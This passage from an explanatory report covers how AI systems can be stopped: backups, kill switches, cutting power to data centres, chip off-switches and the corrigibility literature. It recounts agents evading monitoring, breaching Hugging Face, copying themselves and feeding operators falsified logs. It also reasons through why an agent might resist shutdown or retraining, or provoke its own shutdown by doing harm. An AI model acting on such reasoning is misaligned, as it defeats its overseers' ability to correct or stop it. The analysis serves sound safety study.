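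Perez notes that in a common fail-safe design for process plants, a loss of power or signal drives the plant towards a safe state. An orchestrator instead keeps a service going when the signal is lost, because its designers regarded an outage as the main danger. The agency could apply the plant's rule to its agent by making every copy check the agency's own server for a permission notice every ten minutes and stop if it found none. This would also stop copies that the administrator has forgotten, unless someone has removed the check from their program. But a fault on that server would halt all claims.

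Permission to run that expires is more useful when a model is installed on portable devices. Suppose caseworkers carry 200 tablets, each with a small model that drafts letters during home visits. The agency sends a command to disable the model, and 170 tablets respond. The other 30 are in bags, in basements or switched off. If the agency sends the command only once, those 30 never receive it. If a management server stores the command, each tablet collects it the next time it connects, but a lost tablet may never reconnect. An expiring permission would disable the model on that tablet too.

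If a device can cause physical harm, someone nearby also needs a way to stop it. Perez imagines an agent that lets a connected oven overheat while the only person at home is a child with no account on the system. A remote command may arrive too late or not at all, and the oven has no switch the child could use.

Restoring a backup can restart an AI system days after its shutdown. A backup of the whole system contains the settings from the day it was made, including the targets, the schedules and the saved keys. Suppose the agency's storage fails on Wednesday, two days after the shutdown, and the cloud company's night team restores Sunday's backup. All twelve replicas return, along with the two o'clock job. Keys that the services have revoked will still fail, but the contractor's forgotten key would work if the backup contained it. The night team isn't at fault, because nobody told it about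 the order. The agency can prevent this by labelling every backup that contains the agent and requiring staff to restore it on an isolated network, where they can delete the agent before reconnecting anything.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, lost more than $460 million because a function it had stopped using nine years earlier started running again. The function was part of conventional trading software, with no AI involved, and nobody had ordered Knight to shut it down. The case is relevant because the program around an AI model is also conventional software and can fail in the same way.

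The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the American stock markets, investigated. Its *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes SMARS, a program that split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. One of the program's functions, Power Peg, relied on a counter to stop the small orders once the customer had received all the shares. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left its code on the servers, where an incoming order could still activate it. In 2005 programmers moved the counter elsewhere in SMARS without testing whether Power Peg still worked.

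In late July 2012 Knight installed new code on its SMARS servers so that customers could use a new trading scheme at the New York Stock Exchange. The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg, and it reused the marker that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician missed one of the eight servers. Knight did not require a second person to check the installation, so nobody noticed.

When trading opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the marked orders correctly. On the eighth server, the marker activated Power Peg, which had no working counter and so kept trading after customers had all their shares. SMARS made about four million trades from 212 customer orders in about 45 minutes, or roughly 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with billions of dollars' worth of stock positions it had never meant to take.

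Staff looked for the cause while SMARS was still connected to the market. In one attempt at a fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, since going back to the previous version is a normal response to a bad update. But those servers still had the old Power Peg code, and incoming orders still carried the marker, so the fault spread from one server to the other seven and more orders set it off.

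Disconnecting SMARS from the market would have stopped the trading even if nobody understood the fault. Knight had no procedure for halting SMARS when it behaved abnormally, and the SEC found that Knight's technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Elsewhere in the company, some of one trading group's strategies shut down automatically if losses passed a limit. From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30.

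Ten months earlier, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its desks quoted prices on a Monday morning using test data left over from a weekend disaster-recovery test. Knight added a check of the test data to its recovery checklist and made some changes to the system involved. The SEC criticised it for fixing only that exact problem, without asking whether other systems could also send bad orders.

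Knight settled the case for $12 million without admitting or denying the findings (SEC, 2013). The SEC thought a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the event.

The benefits agency could repeat Knight's mistake after a partial shutdown. Suppose a regulator bans the agent's automatic refusals, and the contractor switches them off but leaves the code in place. A year later an update reuses the old setting for something harmless, but one server misses the update and starts refusing claims again. If staff then reinstall last year's version everywhere, every server may start refusing claims. The agency should remove the banned function from every live server, have a second person check that it is gone, and keep the investigators' copy somewhere that cannot receive claims.

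### How far a stop can reach

The administrator at the benefits agency can set her own targets to zero, but any other organisation that has the model controls its own copies.

| Where the model runs | Who can stop it | What remains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The developer's own service | The developer | Stored weights, and customers' programs, which may switch to another model |
| A cloud reseller's service | The reseller, and the developer if their contract gives it control | The reseller's stored copy, and customers' programs |
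| A private installation | The organisation that runs it | Weights on its disks and in its backups |
| A fine-tuned derivative | Whoever runs the derived weights | The original model and any other derivatives |
| Open weights | Each user, for that user's copy only | Everybody else's copies |
| A blockchain or an anonymous host | Whoever holds a control key, or the host | Code and money on the blockchain, and copies with other hosts |

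A shutdown is most complete when customers use the model through the developer's own service, as they did when Anthropic withdrew its two models in June 2026. According to a legal commentary on that shutdown published by Mondaq, disconnecting users from a data centre is the simplest kind of kill switch, and it works for nearly all current AI because nearly all of it runs in third-party data centres. Keeping the model on British servers would not protect a British customer, since the supplier can still connect to them and shut the service down. The contract is unlikely to help either, because Anthropic's standard terms let the company suspend the service when the law prohibits providing it, and exclude liability for the customer's losses.

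A cloud reseller runs another company's model on its own machines and sells access to it. If the contractor buys the agent's model this way, the agent may keep working after an order that only requires the developer to close its own service. The developer can cut off the reseller's customers only if it has kept technical control of the reseller's copy or a contractual right to demand a stop. An authority can usually find a large cloud company and serve an order on it, but it first has to know that the company has a copy, so the developer's list of resellers is one of the first documents to ask for.

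In a private installation, an organisation runs the weights on its own servers. The Mondaq commentary points out that an outsider can stop such a copy only with remote access, and only if the user has not tampered with the device to block the command. Some customers choose a private installation because they want no outside connection, for instance to protect medical records. The developer can end the licence, which makes further use unlawful, but the servers keep running until somebody at the customer turns them off, which may take a visit from an inspector.

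Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on new examples, which changes its weights. When a customer does this inside the developer's service, the developer holds the resulting derivative and can stop it. When the customer does it on its own machines, the developer may not know that the derivative exists. Some derivatives are small files of adjustments that stop working if the user loses access to the original model. Others are complete models that run without it. An order that names only "Model A" could miss a complete derivative that its maker calls "Housing Assistant". The order should cover any model whose weights derive from the original, and the authority should test the derivatives for the fault that led to the order, because further training may or may not have removed it.

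### When the weights are public

A developer that has published a model's weights can remove its download page, and the hosting site can delete copies that other people uploaded. Neither step affects files that users have already downloaded.

A team of Microsoft researchers published the weights of the language model WizardLM-2 in April 2024 and took them down about a day later, explaining that they had missed a required test for toxic output. By then other people had downloaded the files, and some put copies back online. The model remained available even though the developer had withdrawn it quickly and voluntarily, which are unusually good conditions for a recall.

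Removing the official copy can still reduce use, because casual users may not look for an unofficial one. The largest models need expensive servers, so many people who use open weights rent a hosting company's machines, and an authority can give orders to that company. A small model that runs on a laptop is much harder to suppress. Whatever the model's size, nobody can list all the copies or show that the model has stopped everywhere.

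The case for open weights rests partly on this fact. An organisation with its own copy does not depend on a supplier that may withdraw the service, whether by choice or on a foreign government's orders. The June directive cut off customers in Britain without warning, and the Mondaq commentary describes heavy reliance on foreign technology as increasingly risky, most of all in AI. If the order was a mistake, users with their own copies could keep using the model while the supplier contested it. The benefits agency could also use an open model without sending claimants' medical letters to another company.

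Open weights also let outside researchers examine the model itself and repeat a test on exactly the same version years later, whereas the developer of a hosted model may change or retire it. An operator has complete control over its own copy of an open model, so the benefits agency could stop its copy without the developer's help, and the developer could not switch it back on.

These are strong arguments for publishing a model when the worst likely misuse is limited, as with a model that drafts letters. They are weaker for a model that could help an attacker disable a power grid, because a developer that discovers the danger after publication cannot recall the weights. The developer of such a model could first offer it through its own service, where it can still be withdrawn, and publish the weights only after outsiders have had several months to look for problems. This would delay the benefits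 of open weights, and outsiders would not find every danger, but the delay would have given the WizardLM-2 team time to notice the missing test.

### Blockchains and anonymous hosts

A blockchain is a record that many independent computers keep identical copies of. It can store programs called smart contracts, which run whenever someone sends them a valid request. Large language models need far too much computation to run this way, so an agent described as running "on a blockchain" usually keeps its money and spending rules in a smart contract, while its model and most of its program run on ordinary rented servers.

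The contract may be impossible to stop. If its builders included a pause function, whoever holds the key can pause it. Otherwise, no single company or official can delete the contract, because the other computers on the network continue to store and run it. But without the servers, the contract only holds money and follows fixed rules. Stopping the servers stops the agent's decisions until someone with the program and the right keys rents new servers.

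An anonymous host rents out servers without revealing who or where it is, often for cryptocurrency. The host can switch off an agent running on its servers at any time, but an authority that cannot identify the host has nobody to send a shutdown order to. The authority may still be able to trace the servers to a data centre and have them disconnected. The agent's owner can prepare for this by keeping a second copy with another host.

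An agent with money and permission to rent servers might arrange the second copy itself. In controlled tests reported by the UK's AI Security Institute in December 2025, two leading models succeeded more than 60 percent of the time at tasks involved in copying themselves to other machines. However, the institute thought a real attempt was unlikely to succeed. The benefits agent could not rent a server if its account lacked permission and could spend money only on approved rent payments.

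## Cutting off servers, networks and power when the operator does not act

Someone at the operator must be willing to revoke credentials and delete schedules. If the operator refuses, has lost control of its own system or is unknown, the authority has to turn to the developer, the data centre, the network companies or the electricity supplier. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from Brown University, examined how this would work in the United States and concluded that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut off an AI system's power at short notice.

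The paper is about loss of control, in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous system. It excludes misuse and ordinary faults, because in those cases an authority can order an owner to act. In its example, a mid-sized firm licenses a model from a leading developer, trains it further for commercial cyber operations, and runs it in a colocation data centre, a building where many customers rent space for their machines. Over several weeks the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems, and extracts payments disguised as consulting fees. It also feeds the firm falsified logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong.

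### An intrusion from an unknown source

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were running commands on those servers by 11 July. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, as Perez notes, and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not connect the intrusion to its agents until 20 July. For about nine days, even a regulator with all the powers it needed would not have known which operator to name in an order.

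Hugging Face's defence protected only its own systems. The agents kept working inside OpenAI's network, where they gained administrator access to a research cluster before OpenAI began stopping the test runs on 19 July. An authority trying to cut off agents like these could start with the victim's logs, which may identify the hosting companies the traffic came through, and ask those companies who was paying for the servers. That takes time, and the victim has to be willing to share its logs.

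### The six steps

Colgan and colleagues rank the possible responses from most to least precise. The actors and reasons for failure in the table are theirs. The delays are rough estimates, based on real cases where any exist.

| Step | Who acts | Legal route | Likely delay | Why it may fail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Detection | Developer or operator | None needed | Minutes to weeks | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely |
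| 2. Voluntary disconnection and revocation | Developer or cloud company | None needed | Minutes to days | The agent holds credentials that nobody knows about |
| 3. Shutdown of the model | Developer | Voluntary, or a government order to the developer | Hours, if the developer controls every copy | Copies run on machines the developer does not control |
| 4. Shutdown of the facility | Data-centre operator | Voluntary, or a court order | Minutes if willing, days or longer if not | The operator refuses, is unreachable or has itself been compromised |
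| 5. Compelled network disconnection | Network carriers, internet exchanges, colocation company | Existing powers are untested, badly suited or both | As long as the slowest company takes | One missed connection is enough |
| 6. Grid disconnection | Utility, grid operator, government | No quick route; perhaps a court order in the end | Days or longer, plus the life of the backup supply | Backup power keeps the site running, or the agent moves abroad |

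Detection can be the slowest step. One team at OpenAI noticed some of the agents' forbidden activity in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not grasp its significance. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that OpenAI had closely monitored only its "highest risk workloads".

In the white paper's example, the second and third steps fail because of ordinary business arrangements. The agent opens new accounts under the firm's verified billing relationship, so nobody has a complete list of what to revoke. The developer's licence governs what the firm may build and sell but gives the developer no control over the running agent, so the developer cannot comply if an official orders it to stop the agent. Colgan and colleagues criticise current policy proposals for concentrating on who should decide to stop a system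 and neglecting how anyone would carry out the decision. The AI Kill Switch Act, for example, is aimed mainly at developers.

The fourth step is the most promising when companies will not act voluntarily. Staff at a data centre can switch off one customer's machines and leave the rest running, and a court can order them to do so. In an urgent case, an American judge can issue a temporary order within a day, but somebody first has to assemble evidence that persuades the judge. In the example, the firm's own evidence would suggest that nothing is wrong.

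Disconnecting the network leaves the agent running but unable to reach anyone. Unlike cutting the power, it preserves the contents of the servers' memory, which investigators may need. But a large data centre buys its connections from several companies, and the authority has to contact all of them. Perez proposes an emergency power to order interruptions at this level of infrastructure, together with a duty to maintain the ability to stop an agent at every site where that is possible. The proposal would shorten the argument over legal powers, but the authority would still have to identify every connection.

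An authority would reach the sixth step only if the others had failed. Colgan and colleagues list four ways this could happen: the developer is unwilling to act, the developer is unable to act, the system is using the developer's own credentials and monitoring against the developer, or people cannot agree quickly enough that they have lost control. They add that a capable system could cause all four by deceiving or pressuring the people in charge. The worry is reasonable, but the test evidence they cite concerns only the first two steps, where agents have shown signs of evading monitoring and have used credentials unknown to their operators.

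### What could defeat an order to cut the power

Colgan and colleagues identify five ways an order to cut the power can fail. These include difficulty finding the agent's hardware, backup power at the site, and legal and institutional uncertainties. The hardware is hard to find because running a model takes far less computing power than training one, so the sites that could run a dangerous agent are smaller, more numerous and less visible than the sites that could have produced it.

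Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) explains that electricity law has no rules for an industrial site that must be disconnected from the grid immediately because its computers are harming people thousands of miles away. A court might eventually order the disconnection, but by then the agent could have copied itself elsewhere.

Colgan and colleagues accept that governments might quickly disregard legal obstacles in a civilisational emergency. They are more concerned about the middling case, in which a moderately dangerous system runs on hardware that somebody can identify. In June the government had two Anthropic models taken offline in a hurry, but this does not show that it could shut down a system without the operator's cooperation, because Anthropic controlled the service and complied.

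The white paper covers only US domestic authority and leaves out international coordination. It also assumes that the agent cannot quickly set itself up elsewhere, although it acknowledges that some agents seem able to. Cutting off a site works only if the agent needs more time to move than the authority needs to detect it, obtain an order and wait for the site's backup power to run out. If detection takes two days, the order takes one and the backup power lasts two, the agent has five days to find another server.

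### How a data centre runs without the grid

Data centre owners prepare for grid failures. When the supply drops, batteries take over almost at once and power the machines until diesel generators start. The generators can then run until they run out of fuel or break down. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which data centres lost their grid connection and backup power kept them running.

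pv magazine's *Flexing their intelligence* (2026) describes an event on this scale. In July 2026 a transmission line fault in Ashburn, Virginia, which has more data centres than anywhere else in the world, prompted data centres to switch to their emergency supplies. The load on the grid fell by more than 3 gigawatts almost instantly, roughly the output of three large nuclear reactors. To the grid operator, a site that has moved to its generators looks much like a site that has shut down, so a falling meter reading is poor evidence that an agent has stopped.

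US officials can already get data centres off the grid quickly when electricity is short. In July the Energy Department told data centres on the East Coast to use their generators during a heatwave, leaving more grid power for air conditioning (Hale, 2026, *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*). In October an emergency order let an electricity distributor direct large customers onto backup power (Combs, 2026, *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres*). Both measures are meant to keep the computers running.

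Some new data centres will hardly need the grid. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* reports that the research firm Cleanview counted 59 planned or existing sites, with a combined capacity of about 90 gigawatts, whose owners intend to generate power on site. Another firm, Occam Edge, tracks 12 projects, totalling 10.6 gigawatts, that would get most of their power this way. Critics doubt that much of this capacity will be built. But one small off-grid data centre in Virginia kept running on diesel generators when its gas turbines failed for 24 hours.

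At a site that generates its own power, an order to the local utility achieves little or nothing. The authority would have to order the owner to stop the power plant, or a supplier to stop delivering gas, and it may have no regulator to ask for help. In 2025, New Mexico legislators passed an amendment that exempts self-powered networks of 20 megawatts or more from state regulation unless they seek to sell electricity to a public utility. Guzman (2026), in *How a law to allow microgrids made way*, reports that one legislator had expected the amendment to help hospitals, schools and fire departments, and later realised that it had cleared the way for Project Jupiter, a 1,400-acre AI campus.

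Sites that can run without the grid can still break down. Axios reports that an OpenAI-linked site in Abilene, Texas, went offline for days at a time because of trouble with power and cooling equipment. But an authority cannot plan on a breakdown. To shut down a generator deliberately, somebody has to stop the fuel deliveries and wait for the fuel to run out, or go into the building and turn the generator off. A police officer who can lawfully enter the building can also have the agent's own servers switched off, which is faster and leaves everyone else's running. Disconnecting a site from the grid is therefore least useful where the backup power is best.

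### Hospitals and other customers

Suppose the firm's agent runs on three racks of servers in a colocation building that also houses a hospital's patient records and the housing-benefit agency's payment system. If the utility cuts the building's power, generators keep all three systems running until the fuel runs out two days later. The systems then stop at nearly the same time, so the hospital loses access to its records, and the agent has had two days' warning.

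Switching off the three racks would harm nobody else, so an authority should try hard to get an order for the racks before it considers cutting power to the whole building. If it has to do that, it should first tell the hospital to move its records to another site or prepare to work on paper. In the white paper's example, the agent has broken into hospital systems and may be reading the hospital's email, so the warning should go by telephone or by hand.

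Waiting can also harm patients. An agent already interfering with hundreds of organisations may endanger more of them than a short, planned loss of records at one hospital. Cutting power to a whole district is more dangerous, because a hospital's own generators may fail and people who depend on medical equipment at home may have no generator. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, warns that a loss of power infrastructure on the largest scale could affect life-support equipment for billions of people.

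### Planning for an emergency

Much of the early work on such emergencies comes from RAND, an American research institute. Gruetzemacher summarises several of its 2025 studies. Somani and colleagues proposed a preparedness framework that stresses each organisation's readiness and coordination between organisations. Boudreaux and colleagues argued that governments should start planning now and outlined how to begin.

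In a preliminary study, RAND's Michael Vermeer explored three technical responses to an extreme case, an AI system spread across the world's computers. The first is a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere, whose electromagnetic pulse can destroy electronics over a wide area. The second is shutting down the global internet, and the third is using specialised AI tools built to fight the rogue system. The first two would also disable much of what people need to survive the emergency.

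Gruetzemacher's own framework matches the response to the type of incident. If systems interact in ways nobody intended, he recommends circuit breakers, which are automatic stops that operators install in advance and can quickly reset, like the trading halts stock exchanges use when prices crash. If a system deliberately resists human control, he recommends a planned series of harsher measures, from isolating individual machines to shutting down parts of the power supply.

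The weak point is deciding which category an incident belongs to. In mid-July Hugging Face could see an intruder but could not tell whose it was or what it was trying to do, so an official would have struggled to put the incident in either category. Gruetzemacher recognises that the categories overlap, and he leaves detection and verification outside his framework. A reversible network disconnection is a sensible first measure in both cases because it allows time to work out which category applies.

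He also distinguishes containing a system from removing the threat. An authority that reconnects a data centre as soon as the intrusions stop may restart a dormant copy on a forgotten device, so it needs to search for copies while the connections are still down. Because long outages are hard to bear, he wants governments to strengthen food, medicine and power supplies beforehand. Officials will be more willing to order a necessary cut if they know that hospitals can manage for a week.

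### Automated shutdown

OpenAI told two members of Congress, Greg Casar and Doris Matsui, in a letter that its engineers were developing "automated shutdown capabilities" (Reuters, *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says*, 2026). For now, people still carry out the shutdown (Constantin, *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability*, 2026). Monitoring software reads a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, and alerts researchers and security engineers when something looks dangerous. For the most severe alerts, these staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI eventually wants shutdowns in severe cases to happen without human involvement.

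The 30-minute rule is good because it leads to a pause when there is doubt. OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, which would have left ample time. But OpenAI made this assessment itself, after using what it learned from the incident to improve its monitoring. Members of Congress cannot check the claim against the logs because OpenAI did not send the logs to them. *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026), from Rep. Greg Casar's office, quotes him calling the response "insufficient".

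An automatic switch also works only if a monitor notices the problem. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a test in which Anthropic ran its monitoring ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. The monitoring missed 20 of the attacks in all ten runs and caught only eight every time. The test comes from a risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, a model Anthropic has since replaced, so its newer monitoring may do better. Removing people from the decision would save up to half an hour on attacks the monitor catches, but it would not help with those the monitor misses.

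Salesforce's MuleSoft sells companies an "Agent Kill Switch" for their own agents. It can halt a single request, one agent or a company's whole account, and it blocks the agent's credentials. MuleSoft claims that the order holds even if the agent tries to evade it, but the switch presumably can't block a credential that nobody knows about. Like OpenAI's system, it helps only if the operator wants to stop the agent.

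### Off-switches in chips

A switch inside the chip could work without the operator's cooperation. TechRadar's *The models are really devious* reports that OpenAI's hardware chief wants real-time kill switches built into clusters of AI chips. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) gives a detailed design for a dead man's switch, which works like the expiring permission for the caseworkers' tablets. Petrie chose this approach because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that is in an unknown place, shielded and disconnected from the internet.

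Each chip would contain thousands of small circuits called security blocks. A block generates a random number and sends it, probably through the chip's owner, to whoever authorises the chip's use. The authoriser signs a licence for that number with a secret key. The block checks the signature against a public key built into the circuit and, if it is valid, adds to a stored allowance. Each operation uses one unit of the allowance, and when none is left the block stops doing its share of the chip's work.

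The random number prevents anyone from reusing an old licence. Petrie puts the chance that a new number matches an old one at about 10⁻²⁵, after five years of twice-daily licences for a million chips with a thousand blocks each. His inputs give about a tenth of that, but either figure is negligible.

The large number of blocks is the main protection against tampering. An attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging the ordinary circuits beside them, and repeat the work on every chip. Each block has about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use only about half a percent of the 80 billion transistors on an Nvidia H100.

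Petrie suggests licences that last for days so that a network failure does not halt lawful users, but this also lets a chip run for days after the authoriser refuses to renew its licence. Each licence allows a set number of operations, so an agent could make it last longer by working slowly. Three days' allowance at full speed would last twelve days at a quarter of the speed. However, the allowance returns to zero whenever the chip starts up, so a power cut that outlasted the generators would leave the chips locked even after the electricity came back.

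The authoriser would still have to know which chips the agent was using, or stop innocent users' chips as well. Chips already in service would have no security blocks. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) proposed adding a licence check to existing chips through their firmware, the basic software that controls the hardware. Petrie estimated that this might take a year, but a determined attacker with physical access might get round it. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, also proposed licensed chips in 2024. Axios notes that countries with access to such chips would have to coordinate so that all the most advanced ones had the mechanism.

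### The switch as a target

Anyone who can stop a large share of the world's AI chips is an attractive target. Petrie's list of threats includes two against the authoriser's keys. An attacker who copied the keys could issue unlimited licences, and the switch would no longer stop anything. Destroying every copy of the keys would permanently disable all the chips that depended on them, including those in hospitals.

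Petrie's remedies include keeping backups in several places and requiring several independent parties to approve each licence. If a licence needs approval from *k* of *n* parties, a thief has to obtain *k* keys, while a saboteur has to disable *n* − *k* + 1. With five parties and a threshold of three, the thief and the saboteur each need three keys. Raising the threshold to four makes theft harder, but it lets a saboteur who disables two keys, or two governments in a dispute with the rest, shut down everything. Backups make sabotage harder but give a thief more copies to steal.

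Petrie also recommends separate keys for separate batches of chips, which would limit the damage if a key were stolen or lost. An off-switch for the power supply raises the same problem, since a system that lets a utility disconnect a data centre remotely also gives an intruder a way to do it. Gruetzemacher favours physical shutdown controls for energy infrastructure, operated by people. A remote intruder could not operate these controls, but the person on site may be unreachable, unwilling or deceived.

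## Why an agent may have reason to avoid being shut down

Forgotten keys, backup generators and reluctant managers can keep a system running without the agent's help. A capable agent could also resist shutdown itself, because it can usually get more of its task done if it keeps running. The shutdown problem is how to design a useful agent that shuts down when told to and does not try to stop people from giving the instruction. In the literature on this problem, words like "prefer" and "value" describe a pattern in an agent's choices and do not imply that it has feelings or fears its own end.

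### The argument from unfinished work

Staying in operation helps an agent achieve many different goals, so an agent may have reason to avoid being shut down even if nobody gave it a survival instinct. An agent that decides benefit claims and one that fetches coffee have different goals, but both fail if they stop early. As the AI researcher Stuart Russell put it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead" (quoted in Thornley 2024, *The shutdown problem*). The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro made the basic argument in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom restated it in 2012. Bostrom argued that some intermediate aims, such as staying in operation, help an agent "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations" (quoted in Thorstad 2026, *Revisiting the shutdown problem*).

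Suppose the benefits agent values finishing the night's claims at 10 and leaving them unfinished at 0. It expects someone to shut it down before it finishes with probability *p*. If it does nothing, it can expect 10 × (1 − *p*). If it can rule out the shutdown at a cost of *c*, it can expect 10 − *c*. Prevention is therefore the better choice whenever

*c* < 10*p*

If an agent would lose 10 units of value by being shut down and puts the chance of shutdown at 30 percent, preventing it is worth up to 3 units to the agent. At 1 percent, preventing it is still worth up to 0.1 units, which might be enough to justify creating a timed job that restarts the program. The operator can make this harder, for instance by denying the agent's account permission to create timed jobs.

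An agent can have a similar reason to resist changes to its goals. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) points out that an agent will usually achieve less of its goal if someone replaces that goal with another, even if the agent understands that its makers intended the other goal all along. Suppose the benefits agent's goal is to close as many claims as possible, and the contractor suspends it for retraining so that it treats hyphenated surnames fairly. The retrained agent would close fewer claims, so the original has a reason to avoid the retraining. It might also behave well until it was capable enough to avoid correction, which Bostrom calls a "treacherous turn".

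These reasons do not apply to simple software. Soares and colleagues accept that programmers can easily make a less powerful agent stop at the press of a button. The problem arises when an agent can consider alternatives, such as disabling the shutdown code, persuading staff not to press the button, or building another agent that has no button. Thornley's example of a safe system is MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, which has no information that people can shut it down and no way to stop them.

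### Rewarding the agent for shutting down

One apparent remedy is to give the agent a fixed reward, *s*, for shutting down. If it leaves the button alone, its expected reward is then 10 × (1 − *p*) + *ps*. Preventing shutdown still yields 10 − *c*, but the agent can now also cause its own shutdown and receive *s* − *c*. The table uses a 30 percent chance of shutdown (*p* = 0.3) and a penalty of 0.6 for either preventing or causing shutdown (*c* = 0.6).

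| Reward for shutdown | Leave the button alone | Prevent shutdown | Cause shutdown | Best choice for the agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 7.0 | 9.4 | −0.6 | Prevent |
| 4 | 8.2 | 9.4 | 3.4 | Prevent |
| 10 | 10.0 | 9.4 | 9.4 | Leave alone |
| 15 | 11.5 | 9.4 | 14.4 | Cause |

The agent leaves the button alone only if the reward lies between 10 − *c*/*p* and 10 + *c*/(1 − *p*). In the example, that is between 8 and about 10.9. If the agent becomes more capable and the cost of interfering falls to 0.06, the range shrinks to between 9.8 and about 10.1. A reward that worked for one agent may therefore fail for a more capable one, even if the task is the same.

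Soares and colleagues prove a general version of this result. The agent will prefer an action that makes shutdown less likely, even if it then does the task less well, when the reward for shutting down is low enough, and an action that makes shutdown more likely when the reward is high enough. In their simplest model, designers can avoid both problems by setting the reward equal to the most the agent could gain by continuing.

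But that amount changes as the agent works. If extra claims arrive and raise the value of finishing to 14, a reward of 10 is too low and the agent prevents shutdown. If half the claims can't be decided and the value drops to 5, the same reward is too high and the agent seeks shutdown. A design called utility indifference adjusts the reward as circumstances change, though it also has faults.

An agent that seeks shutdown may be harmless if it can press its own shutdown button. If only people can press the button, the agent has a reason to make them want to, and Soares and colleagues warn that it might deliberately cause harm to do so. The benefits agent, for example, could refuse a thousand valid claims in one night to get the director to shut it down.

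In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, the philosophers Goldstein and Robinson (2024) propose giving agents the goal of being shut down. They argue that this goal is easier to define than the plausible alternatives. An agent that escaped human control and reached its own off-button would press it, so the goal would also work as a tripwire. The proposal still has to address the risk that an agent unable to reach the button will provoke people into pressing it.

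### What corrigibility requires

Soares and colleagues call an agent corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a correction. Accepting shutdown is only one of the four parts of their definition.

| Requirement | What it would mean for the benefits agent |
| --- | --- |
| Tolerate, and preferably assist, attempts to alter the system or turn it off | When the administrator stops the replicas, the agent starts no new ones, and ideally lists any that she has missed |
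| Do not manipulate or deceive the programmers | Its logs and messages describe its decisions accurately, including the wrong refusals |
| Tend to repair safety measures that break, or at least report the fault | If the stop command no longer reaches one region, the agent alerts the administrator |
| Preserve people's ability to correct the system as it changes itself or creates other agents | Any helper or script the agent creates obeys the same stop command |

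The repair requirement goes beyond not resisting shutdown. An agent that only tolerated shutdown could notice a broken stop command and keep deciding claims, and the operator would discover the fault only in an emergency. But an agent permitted to repair its stop mechanism is also permitted to alter it, which conflicts with Perez's conclusion that a stop must depend on controls the agent cannot change. In a deployed system, it is safer for the agent to report the fault and for a person to fix it, which the definition allows.

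The requirement about other agents matters because shutdowns commonly miss them. *Human Control* (2023) includes it in a formal model, where a system counts as shut down only when any sub-agents have shut down too. The model also separates the agent's decision to obey from the shutdown itself. For example, the benefits agent could obey an instruction by ending its own program, but the system would not count as shut down if a helper were still checking bank details.

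Soares and colleagues set five conditions for the shutdown problem. The agent's goals must give it a reason to shut down when someone presses the shutdown button, but no reason to prevent or cause the press. It may create other agents only if they also obey shutdown commands. Otherwise, it should pursue its ordinary goal as well as it can.

Soares and colleagues found that no design met all five conditions and that the last two conflict. Building a stop command into a new helper takes time that the agent could spend on claims. If its goals place no value on that effort, it will skip the work. If they place unlimited value on it, the agent could spend the whole night rechecking that it can shut down instead of deciding claims. The right amount of effort remains an open question.

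"Shut down" is also hard to define for an agent in the middle of a physical task. If the agent is operating heavy machinery on a building site, an immediate stop might endanger people nearby. But if it first has to dismantle what it has begun, parts of the agent must keep running for hours or days.

Soares and colleagues want an agent that has no incentive to resist shutdown, rather than one that is penalised for deception or for blocking the button. They argue that an agent with something to gain from deception would look for a form of it that the penalty's definition did not cover. They compare such a penalty to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil.

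Requiring that an agent have nothing to gain from avoiding shutdown is a demanding standard. Banks employ clerks who could gain from theft, and rely on locks, audits and the threat of prosecution to prevent it. But a bank has a good idea of what a clerk can do, whereas the designers of a new agent may not know what it is capable of. Until somebody meets the standard, operators will have to rely on restraints such as limited permissions, and retest them with every new model.

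### Thornley's three theorems

The results in *Corrigibility* apply to agents that maximise a numerical measure of success. Thornley proves three theorems about a wider class of agents, using assumptions about how those agents rank outcomes. He does not address parts of corrigibility other than shutdown, such as repairing the shutdown button.

The First Theorem concerns an agent that can influence whether someone presses its shutdown button. It can leave the button alone, try to prevent the press, or try to cause it. The choice affects only the chance of a press, so the agent gives up nothing by trying to change it. Under certain conditions, an agent that prefers to continue will reliably try to prevent the press, and one that prefers to shut down will reliably try to cause it. For example, if trying to prevent the press raises the chance of continuing from 70 to 90 percent, an agent that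 prefers to continue will do so.

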